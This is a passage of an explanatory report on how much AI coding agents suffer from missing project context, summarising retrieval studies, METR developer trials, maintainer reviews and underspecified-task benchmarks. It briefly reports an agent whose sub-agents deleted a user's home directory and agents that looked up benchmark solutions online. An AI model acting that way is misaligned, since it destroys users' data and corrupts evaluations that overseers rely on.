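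An agent that has found the right file must still find the relevant lines in it. In Qin and Xie's cases, the relevant passage was typically 27 lines long and made up less than 5% of its file. *ContextBench* (2026) measured retrieval by line on difficult issues for which experienced developers had marked the code needed for a fix. Four models from 2025 retrieved between 31% and 61% of the needed lines, and between 47% and 70% of the lines they retrieved were irrelevant.

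The models also lost track of code they had found. Before submitting a fix, each had to list the code it considered essential. *ContextBench* measured how much relevant code dropped out between the search and this list. The drop was 18% for GPT-5, 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% for Devstral 2. The measure is imperfect because a model could still use code it left off the list, but the two models with the largest drops also resolved the fewest issues.

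Loading more of the repository into the context window can make this worse. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees keeps the context short to avoid confusing the agent. Another described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, which filled their context windows, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory.

Newer models still have trouble using what they read. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 75 sequences of five related tasks. Each task started in a fresh session, but the code from earlier tasks stayed in the repository. On the first task, the agents read 84% of the original repository functions that a reference solution used. By the fifth, they read only 35%. They read almost all of the functions they had written themselves in earlier tasks, but reused only 67% to 86% of them, depending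 on the set-up.

By the end of the five tasks, half of the sequences contained a function that did much the same work as an existing one. The agents' pass rates barely changed over the tasks, so the duplication did not show up in the test results. An AI model wrote the reference solution, and a good programmer might sometimes have had reasons not to reuse the same functions. Even so, the results show that an agent given the right code will not necessarily build on it.

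### How much can an agent infer?

This evidence can also be read more optimistically, because the repository holds traces of the missing knowledge. Tests record what the code should do, the change history shows what engineers added and later removed, and similar code shows how the team usually solves a problem. If every new column in the invoice file went at the end for ten years, a careful agent could guess the rule from the history. One practitioner in Lyu and colleagues' study described recovering usable project knowledge from such traces. PRAXIS itself shows that agents can turn hidden rules into text without help from the original developers.

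Agents can also navigate code that looks unfamiliar, although it takes them more work. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised well-known open-source projects by changing names, reordering code and rewriting parts of it without altering what it did. A class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. On SWE-bench Verified, the success rates of four models fell by 6 to 14 percentage points, and more than four fifths of the extra actions they took were exploration. Scores on famous repositories therefore probably overstate how well agents would do in a private one. But on issues created after the models' release, the same disguise left success rates unchanged and only increased the cost. This suggests that some of the models' advantage on the undisguised code came from memory, and that they could manage without familiar cues when they had no solution to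 remember.

An agent can't always infer a team's current conventions from similar code, because old code contains habits the team has since abandoned. Even a pattern that appears 200 times may be one the team is trying to get rid of. *ContextCov* (2026) notes that agents often imitate nearby patterns even when these conflict with the project's documented standards.

These studies offer little direct evidence that stronger models infer more, though one would expect them to. In Qin and Xie's tests, GPT-5.5 chose relevant files about as accurately as GPT-5.4. That comparison covers only two similar models, and newer ones have since overtaken both, so it is weak evidence of what the best current agents can do.

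Even a capable model cannot recover every missing fact from the repository, because different histories can produce identical files. The invoice code may look the same whether or not a customer's software depends on the column order. A capable agent can often avoid the problem anyway. It may know from general experience that other programs read exported files by position, and put the new column at the end to be safe. Better judgement of this kind could reduce the need for project context, but only where some option is safe in either case. An agent asked to shorten the bank connection's 30-second timeout has to either change it or leave it alone. If the number came from a contract, the agent needs the contract or someone who has read it.

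## Does missing context show in the work that AI produces?

If agents lack project context, developers who use them should lose time on corrections, and reviewers should reject some of the code. METR has looked for both effects in large open-source projects. It timed developers working with and without AI, had its staff read an agent's code after running the automatic tests, and asked maintainers whether they would accept AI-written pull requests. All three studies, which used models from 2024 and 2025, made AI look less capable than benchmark scores did. It is harder to say how much of the difference comes from missing context, because weak or careless programming causes many of the same problems.

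Open-source projects are also a fairly mild test of the effects of missing context, because they hold most of their discussions in public. An agent in a company's private codebase is likely to be missing more context.

### A trial with developers in their own repositories

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers. On average, they had worked on their repository for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The repositories averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

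Each developer listed real issues they wanted to resolve, mostly jobs of up to two hours, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which issues the developer could use AI for. The developers completed 136 issues with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the leading models in early 2025. The times they reported included time spent on any changes that reviewers asked for.

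The developers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, but issues took them 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards they still believed AI had reduced their time by 20%. They had defined the issues before the random assignment, so they could not appear faster with AI by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

### How strong is the evidence that context was the cause?

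Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and concluded that five probably contributed to it. One was "implicit repository context", meaning undocumented knowledge that the developers relied on and the AI lacked.

| Probable cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Over-optimism about AI | Developers predicted a 24% saving and later reported a 20% saving |
| Familiarity with the repository | AI slowed developers more on issues where they had more experience or less need to look things up |
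| Large, complex repositories | Developers' remarks, and the size and age of the repositories |
| Unreliable AI output | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its code |
| Implicit repository context | Developers' remarks |

One developer said that AI acts like a new contributor and "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another knew what data would pass through a piece of code, and that one line had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The model lacked this context, and the developer found such things very hard to explain to it. The line, like the "deprecated" values in Meta's pipeline, looks removable to anyone who has not been told otherwise.

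These are only remarks, from developers who misjudged the effect of AI on their own speed by about 40 percentage points. They could have misjudged the reasons too, although noticing that a model doesn't know about a particular line is easier than estimating time saved over several months. Developers may also well say yes when asked directly whether the AI lacked context, and the researchers say that they often asked targeted questions to follow up their own initial hypotheses and cannot rule out bias as a result.

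The evidence on developers' familiarity with their tasks is better. In the second half of the study, before starting each task, developers rated their experience with that type of task and how well they could manage without reference material. AI slowed them more when they had a lot of experience or could work from memory. Becker and colleagues call this moderate evidence. It fits the idea that an agent helps least when the person already has the context, but it does not show that the agent lacked context. A developer who can make a change from memory in ten minutes may lose time by writing a prompt and checking the result, however much context the model has.

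The figures on unreliable output have a similar problem. A developer might reject a suggestion because the model had no information about a local convention or because the code contained an ordinary programming mistake, and the acceptance rate does not distinguish the two.

Missing context also can't explain the slowdown unless developers were somewhat over-optimistic about the AI. They were free to ignore it on any issue, so if they had recognised the issues where it knew too little, they could have done those by hand and lost almost no time.

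Some developers had the opposite experience, in which the AI supplied project context that they lacked. One said that Cursor found a helper function for tests that they "didn't even know existed" in their own codebase.

The trial did not directly test the effect of implicit context, either by giving only some developers' agents a written account of the relevant context or by having the same developers also work in unfamiliar repositories. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to test the factors separately. Implicit context may plausibly have contributed to the slowdown, but the direct evidence for it is weaker than for familiarity or unreliable output.

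### The 19% slowdown is out of date

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) published results covering 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. It estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% for the new recruits (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase), but both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

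The true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task took. METR therefore treats the data as very weak evidence about the size of the change. Its *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the data suggest "material acceleration" from the newer models.

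The returning developers presumably knew their repositories at least as well as before. If AI now speeds them up, the context it still lacks is not enough to cancel the benefit of better tools. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and less mature. If years of accumulated context were the main obstacle, AI would be expected to help more on those projects, but the estimated gain was smaller for the new recruits. The intervals overlap too much for this difference to be real evidence against the context explanation, but it doesn't support that explanation either.

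Later figures are inconclusive. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR asked. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

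The latest experiment, a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two models. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. The result suggests that the models are improving rapidly, but it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. Because everyone had the same set task, the pilot also reveals little about work in a codebase that the person knows well.

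### Code that passed its tests but was not ready to merge

METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, examines code for problems that completion times do not show. It uses 18 issues from two repositories in the first trial. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with about 8 million lines of code, and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool with about 100,000. The human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. METR gave the issues to a simple agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked without human help.

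METR first ran the agent's code against tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions and that the agent had not seen. The agent passed all the tests for an issue in 38% of runs, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that a maintainer could merge none of them without substantial extra work, including the four that had passed every test.

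| Problem | Share of the 11 that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or incorrect | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as wordy or fragile code | 64% | 50% |

Every pull request had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair one that had passed its tests, about a third of the time the original job took. The estimate is rough because the people who made it had not written the original code.

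METR also considered whether the agent lacked information it needed, such as a detail that developers had settled by email or on Slack. METR staff read all 18 issues, found them clear, and concluded that no private knowledge was necessary. Both projects hold their discussions in public and document their code well. The conclusion is a judgement, because nobody tested it by having a skilled outsider attempt the same issues. It also covers only whether the agent could solve the issues, and a reviewer may expect more than that.

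Even so, a newcomer can learn most of these standards from the repository. The issue may not mention documentation or test coverage, but in a mature project the neighbouring files show what both should look like. The agent's main failure therefore seems to be that it did not look for the standards or did not follow them.

One stdlib-js issue was a request for a function that cuts a section out of text. The function had to count an emoji as one character, even though a computer may store it as several. The maintainer's solution calls an existing function to count the characters. The agent wrote its own code to find where each character ends, and added three checks, absent from the maintainer's version, that reject arguments of the wrong type. Such checks would be good practice in many projects. Whether they belong here depends on where this library normally checks its inputs, which a newcomer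 could probably learn by comparing similar functions.

This result may seem to conflict with the complaints from developers in the trial about undocumented knowledge. Those complaints may have come from other repositories. Maintainers may also have absorbed so much public information over the years that they no longer notice using it, while an agent has to find it for each task.

### What maintainers would not accept

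Fifteen pull requests by one model are a small sample, and METR's staff do not maintain those projects. In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which four active maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The pull requests addressed 95 issues from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

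For the main analysis, METR showed maintainers only code that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as rejected. It did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the models.

Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

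The average acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic score after this correction, and 35 points below it without the correction. These gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests, while maintainers accepted about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after the correction.

The correction is uncertain. It relies on only 47 human-written changes, so their true acceptance rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 80%, which would mean a gap of roughly 16 to 29 points. METR also assumes that the maintainers' inconsistency affected human and AI code equally. Some of the human changes were years old, and the new reviewers may not have known why the original reviewers accepted them. If so, some of the apparent inconsistency came from the new reviewers' missing context.

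Minor problems do not fully explain why the maintainers rejected the AI's code. The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being acceptable, and put about 85% of the human changes at least 80% of the way there. Even when METR counted every change above that level as a success, the models scored only about half as well as they had on the automatic tests.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the problem or contained bugs, some broke other code, and others had poor code quality, which included wordiness and ignoring the project's standards. The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests and still did not work properly. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests had only quality problems.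 Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

The corrected gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The projects' standards may differ that much, but Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, who may have been unusually strict or lenient.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a pull request after review. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

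### Missing context or a lack of skill?

Missing context is a likely cause of a mistake if a skilled programmer who was new to the project, and had the same material, would probably have made it too. Needlessly long code, or code that does not do what a clear issue specifies, usually suggests a lack of skill. Missing documentation in a project where every similar function has it suggests a lack of care, since the agent had that context available.

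Broken code elsewhere in the project is harder to classify. An agent can often find the code that depends on a function by searching for it, but it could not have learned by searching that other teams relied on Binns's wafer data.

METR's "code quality" category covers both general faults and breaches of local standards, and METR did not count the two separately. None of the three studies had human newcomers do the same tasks. In METR's earlier experiment on its own repository, reviewers took marks off two of the four timed contractor solutions, so skilled people also submit unacceptable work when they are new to a project.

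The clearest cases of missing context are the anecdotes from the first trial, such as the line kept for backwards compatibility. The larger numbers come from the two studies of finished code, where much of the information the agents needed was public. Those numbers are better evidence that agents failed to find or apply available context, or made ordinary mistakes, than that they lacked insider knowledge.

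### Results for newer models

The 15 pull requests, none of which was ready to merge, all came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The maintainers' study includes later models, but none newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its issues needed much smaller changes, about 17 lines on average compared with more than 500. In that study, acceptance by maintainers rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores. This trend is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because it is no longer statistically significant when METR includes only models that led the field at their release.

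Lu, Pan and colleagues at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tested newer models on a similar question in *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026). More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own repositories and specified what they would require before merging a solution. A solution that misses an essential requirement scores zero, and the others are scored partly on style and readability. As of June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Newer models have since replaced both.

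These scores are not comparable with METR's acceptance rates because the maintainers designed the tasks to be difficult, and Lu and colleagues give no human score. The scores do show that strong models from the first half of 2026 still often wrote code that fell short of maintainers' requirements. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a revised version that also gives zero to runs in which the agent unfairly looked up a solution online.

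FrontierCode's prompts include the project's guidelines for testing, formatting and style, so an agent that breaks one of these rules had access to it. In one task, the agent had to create a single function for printing warnings in a C++ project and use it for every warning. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same today, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place.

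The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the change. An experienced C++ programmer could have seen the problem without knowing the project, because the task was to handle all warnings in one place. A newcomer would have found it harder to predict that the maintainer would reject the whole change over this problem, rather than accept the change and fix those lines later.

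## Do clearer task instructions reduce the need for context?

The maintainer of that C++ project could have prevented the rejection by adding a sentence to the task, such as "every line of a warning has to go through the new function". But the maintainer would have had to foresee the mistake. In experiments, adding missing details to a task often raises agents' success rates by 20 percentage points or more. But someone who knows the project has to supply those details, and that person's time is part of the onboarding cost.

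### What an issue can and cannot contain

An issue can state the goal, the tests the result must pass, where the code is and what constrains the change. Most issues contain much less. Issue 8 in METR's comparison of its staff with outside contractors had the title "Reweighting in bootstrapping" and one sentence: "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." The issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the models METR tested scored zero in all 15 runs.

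An outsider would need to know much more. The version below is an illustration that METR did not write, and details such as where the change belongs are made up.

> We estimate the uncertainty in each model's time horizon by resampling families of similar tasks, then tasks within a family, then runs of a task. We weight each run so that families with many tasks do not dominate the result. We now calculate the weights once, on the full data, and keep them after resampling. Please recalculate them for every resample, using the function from the main analysis. Make the change in the bootstrap script, not the data-preparation stage, because other plots use that stage's output. The central estimates must stay exactly the same; only the confidence intervals should change. Add a test on a small made-up data set, regenerate the affected plots with DVC, our data-versioning tool, and include them in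 the pull request.

This is about ten times as long as the original. A maintainer could probably write it in five to ten minutes, which is a quarter to half of the 20 minutes the fix took.

Clearer instructions can still leave things out. METR gives each task in a family of *n* tasks a weight of 1/√*n*, but the instructions don't cover what to do when resampling draws the same family twice. If a family of four tasks is drawn twice and counted as two families, its eight tasks have a total weight of 8 × 1/√4 = 4. If it is counted as one family of eight, the total is 8 × 1/√8, or about 2.8. A maintainer could probably choose between these in a minute, but might not think of the question until somebody starts writing the code.

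Other gaps are harder to fill in advance. A colleague's script may depend on the old weights without the maintainer knowing. Recalculating the weights may make the analysis three times slower, and someone then has to judge whether the better intervals are worth the extra time. The maintainer could set a limit on running time, but could not list every such trade-off beforehand.

### How LHAW removes information

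Researchers can measure what instructions are worth by removing parts of complete ones. This makes the task underspecified, meaning that its description leaves out something needed to do it correctly. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, did this at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. They used three existing benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, where agents work with many external tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work at a software firm; and SWE-Bench Pro, which contains real issues from large codebases.

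A language model first splits each task description into pieces of information and sorts them into four kinds: the goal, constraints, inputs such as file locations, and context such as business rules. It then scores each piece 0, 0.5 or 1 on criticality (how badly the task would go without it) and on guessability (how easily an agent could guess it). A piece's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability). An essential output filename that nobody could guess has a priority of 1, while an essential input file that the agent might find by listing a folder has a priority of 0.5.

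The model then rewrites the description without one or two of these pieces. It can delete the information, make it vague, or replace it with a generic phrase. In one task, the agent has to color a spreadsheet's header cells sky blue, with an exact color code. In the three rewrites, the agent has to change the color, use "a specific shade of blue", or use "an appropriate color".

In a trial on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash did worst on vague task descriptions, succeeding on 19% of them, compared with 28% of the generic ones and 30% of those with deletions. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads agents to assume they know which file it means, while a complete gap may prompt them to ask about it. The final benchmark uses only deletions.

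Finally, agents try each rewritten task several times. A task is "outcome-critical" if they always fail, "divergent" if results vary, and "benign" if they reliably succeed despite the missing information. Pu and colleagues discard rewrites that have become a different but complete task, such as "find all users" in place of "find all users aged 18 to 34". They ended up with 285 underspecified tasks.

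### How much agents recovered by asking

Agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original description and a list of what was missing. It answered questions about the missing pieces and told the agent to use its own judgment on everything else. The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, and how often it asked a question.

| Benchmark | Model | Full description | Information removed | Removed, but can ask | Runs with a question |
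|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
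| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 69% | 73% | 12% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

On MCP-Atlas, asking recovered between 43% and 67% of the lost performance, depending on the model. On the office tasks, average success fell from 66% to 30%, and asking raised it only to 37%.

On the software issues, three of the four models almost never asked questions, and they gained little or nothing from being able to. GPT-5.2 asked in most runs and gained 22 points, but part of that gain may be an artifact. Without questions, it solved none of the outcome-critical issues and all of the others, which suggests that Pu and colleagues used its own runs to sort the issues. If so, some of its failures would have been bad luck, and a second try would have fixed them without any question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the same outcome-critical issues without help, so whether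 a fact is essential depends partly on the model.

These models date from late 2025 and are no longer current. The benchmark also removes only information that somebody had already written down, and testing newer models would not change this limitation. The simulated user has that information at hand and answers at once. LHAW therefore measures the benefit of stating known facts, but not the difficulty of remembering which facts a newcomer lacks.

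### The cost of asking

Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent would ask less if it thought the user's time was valuable. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting in a live session to answer questions or that the user was very busy and should not be disturbed except to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas, the agent asked 266 questions when the user was available and 124 when the user was busy. Its average progress through the tasks was 39% without questions, and rose by 25.6 points with the available user and 16.7 with the busy one. The additional 142 questions raised the score by about 9 points, roughly half as much per question as the first 124.

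The agent seems to have dropped its less useful questions first, which is what a manager would want. But the burden of answering was only stated in the prompt, and nobody timed a real person stopping work, understanding the question and looking up an answer. Some questions would also have been hard to answer quickly. A common fault was combining several questions in one, and GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary details in 38% of the runs in which it asked any questions.

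### Which details matter in software issues

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, shortened 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, mostly by cutting code samples and error messages. Every model they tested did better when required to question a simulated user, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues. Without such an instruction, the models almost never asked questions, and Qwen 3 Coder did not ask even when told that questions were critical to success.

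The simulated user could also tell agents which files to change. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of issues when it had asked for this information and 38% when it had not. For the newer Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. The agents chose when to ask, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that stronger models depend less on being told which files to change.

In a later study, *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed specific kinds of information from issues. An agent built on a mid-sized open model solved 43.8% of the full issues and 23.7% of the reduced ones. Information about the error, such as the message or the line where the program crashed, appeared to matter most, followed by guidance on how to implement the fix, but the differences between the kinds were not statistically clear.

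The researchers also examined which questions the person who reported an issue could answer. That person can usually say what address appears in an error message, but not what state an internal component was in. The researchers trained a small model to ask for information that was both useful and answerable. Its questions helped the agent as much as GPT-5's did, and it asked an average of 3.0 per issue instead of 5.1.

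### Gaps that appear only during the work

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built tasks with missing details, most of which become apparent only once the agent has started. For example, one task requires a warning about an outdated interface but doesn't give the version number or the wording. Each task is missing three to five such details, and the agent can ask about any of them.

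Four models released by early 2026 solved between 67% and 85% of the software tasks when they had all the information, but only between 1% and 9% when they had to notice the gaps and ask. The models found between 24% and 36% of the gaps. The drop in solved tasks is so large partly because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with a 35% chance of finding each of four independent gaps would find all four in only 1.5% of attempts. Missed gaps would cause fewer failures in ordinary tasks, where some gaps are harmless.

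To check that the gaps were hidden at the start, Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of a set of database tasks without access to the databases. It found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the databases. Someone who writes instructions without looking at the code or data may overlook gaps for the same reason.

Answering an agent's questions as they come up works less well than giving it full instructions at the start. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) took 75 coding tasks with full instructions and had a simulated developer reveal the requirements gradually, while inspecting and criticizing the agent's code. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 48% to 25% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 51% to 27%, while each task cost two to four times as much. When the developer was more forthcoming and explained the requirements when asked,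 each model still solved only 29%. The most common causes of failure were technical mistakes and requirements that the agent had received earlier but forgotten. In about an eighth of the diagnoses, the simulated developer had failed to mention a requirement, so the benchmark overstates how often the agents were at fault.

The most recent evidence concerns new software, where there is little existing code to learn. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. They compared four ways of giving two smaller models the client's requirements:

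| Model | No questions | Questions while coding | Questions before coding | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 26% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 13% | 39% | 71% |

The first request alone was almost useless, and even after a full round of questions, the models did far worse than they would have with complete requirements. The nine models in the study typically stopped asking after fully uncovering only a third to a half of the hidden requirements. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

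Asking questions before coding worked much better than asking them while coding, perhaps because the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. This need not conflict with the finding that gaps appear during the work. Agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the supplied files before they asked, so both studies support reading first, then asking, then writing code. A new project also contains fewer surprises than a company's old codebase.

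Clients do not know all their requirements at the start either. In the real conversations behind these tasks, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, and the rest came later. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also found in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* that new requirements often emerged in later rounds, when simulated users changed their minds. Users who answered vaguely revealed little, no matter how long the agent kept asking.

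### When does delegation save time?

None of these experiments timed a person writing the instructions. A simple calculation shows why that matters. Suppose an expert who knows the project needs time *E* to do a job. Delegating it takes time *S* to write the instructions and time *R* to review the result. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the expert does the whole job. The expected time with delegation is *S* + *R* + (1 − *p*)*E*. This is less than *E* when

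*S* + *R* < *pE*.

METR's maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to review a solution. For a job that takes the expert 5 minutes, *p* must therefore exceed 0.7 even if the instructions take no time to write. If writing them takes a minute, *p* must exceed 0.9, and if it takes more than a minute and a half, delegation cannot save time. The table gives the maximum number of minutes the expert can spend on instructions before delegation stops saving time.

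| Expert's time | Review time | Agent succeeds half the time | Agent succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | never worthwhile | 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| 235 | 3.5 | 114 | 208 |
| 235 | 60 | 57.5 | 151.5 |

The third row uses METR's average review time of 3.5 minutes for its longest job, which is unrealistically short for checking a change that takes four hours to write. The last row uses an hour instead. METR also found that easier issues were quicker to review, so the threshold of 0.7 for a five-minute job is probably somewhat too high. If the longer version of Issue 8 takes seven minutes to write, the agent has to succeed slightly more than half the time.

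The same inequality shows how detailed the instructions should be. Another minute of writing is worthwhile if it raises *p* by more than 1/*E*, which is 20 percentage points for a five-minute job, 5 points for a 20-minute job and less than half a point for a 235-minute job. In *Asking What Matters*, supplying the missing details added about 20 points. With that gain, supplying them is worthwhile if it takes an expert less than 4 minutes for a 20-minute job, or less than 47 minutes for a 235-minute job. The same reasoning applies to answering an agent's question, as long as the time counted includes the interruption.

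Figures for other professional work suggest that review can take up much of the time saved. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports that, on a set of tasks from *GDPval*, a benchmark covering many occupations, experts took 404 minutes on average and reviewers took 109. Reviewers rated GPT-5's work better than the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert has to redo the other 61%, the expected time is about 360 minutes, including review and 4.5 minutes for the model's draft. That is 1.12 times as fast, and the 44 minutes saved would be lost if the instructions took that long to write. A draft can be good enough without being better than an expert's, so 39% probably understates *p*, and newer models would do better. But even a perfect model that needed no instructions could not make this work more than 3.7 times as fast unless review became quicker.

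The inequality also assumes, among other simplifications, that a failed attempt is worthless. METR estimated that agent code that had passed its tests needed 26 minutes of repair, on issues that took people 78 minutes on average. If *p* is zero, the inequality rules out delegation, but repairing such code would still leave 52 minutes for instructions and review.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Suppose the agent still succeeds half the time, but in 5% of cases a fault gets through and later takes four hours to fix. If the expert could do the job in 20 minutes, those faults add an average of 11 minutes per job, compared with the reviewer catching them and the expert doing the work. That is more than the 6.5 minutes available for instructions. Missing context makes such faults more likely.

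The result also depends on who would otherwise do the work. METR's contractor needed 81 minutes for a job that took a maintainer 5, and contractors needed about 8 minutes for a review. On those numbers, an agent that needs no instructions saves a contractor time if it succeeds more than 10% of the time, while the threshold for the maintainer is 70%. But the contractor is less able to write the instructions and more likely to accept a bad result.

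### Who bears the onboarding cost?

One view is that good instructions make project context unnecessary, because an agent that knows exactly what to build, where to put it and how a reviewer will judge it does not need to know why the project works that way. *SWE-Clar* gives this view some support. Complete requirements raised success from about 5% to more than 70%, and the agents had no history with the client.

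The opposing view is that the knowledge is still necessary and whoever writes the instructions now has to supply it. In interviews by Lyu and colleagues, people who build agents described this kind of shift, and one said that "the effort point changed". Writing code now took much less effort, but gathering requirements and coordinating with other teams did not, and reviewing generated code had become a larger part of the job. Skycak, a software developer, gives a similar account of more difficult work in *Q&A*. Skycak finds AI useful for tasks that need little context, but for other tasks finds it fastest to start writing the code and hand over only when the rest is like "paint by numbers". By then, the developer has done much of the work that needs context, and the instructions consist partly of finished code.

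The second view fits the evidence better, although moving the work to the maintainer can still save time. A maintainer who spent months learning a codebase only has to pass on the part that matters for one job. For Issue 8 that might take seven minutes, while the contractor needed about an hour and a half more than the maintainer. Passing on context helps most with long jobs that depend on a few facts the maintainer can easily recall, and least with small fixes or work that is hard because it requires judgments the maintainer cannot make until the code exists.

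An expert can sometimes avoid writing long instructions by letting the agent try first, then recognizing what is wrong with the result. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that product managers now build a demo before they write any requirements, because a demo takes so little work. This approach lowers *S* but raises *R*, and it works only if someone who knows the project looks at the result. The agent may also handle later corrections less well than instructions it had from the start, as *SWE-INTERACT* found.

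If the agent keeps nothing between tasks, the expert also has to supply the same facts for each one. Twenty jobs that each need seven minutes of explanation take more than two hours of the expert's time, even if the explanations barely differ, so teams try to write these facts down once as standing instructions. Until they do, the people who know the codebase best have to write each task's instructions as well as review the results, and adding more agents does not give them more time to do either.

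## Do instruction files in the repository help agents?

Teams often give their agents standing instructions in a context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. In two controlled experiments, agents with such a file completed about as many tasks as agents without one. Meta, however, reports that similar files saved its agents a lot of work. The results seem to differ largely because some files added more than others to what the agent could already find.

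### What a context file contains and when agents read it

A context file for the invoice export might include these lines, which are made up:

> - Run the billing tests with `make test-billing`. The full test suite takes 20 minutes.
> - The code for the monthly export is in `exports/monthly`.
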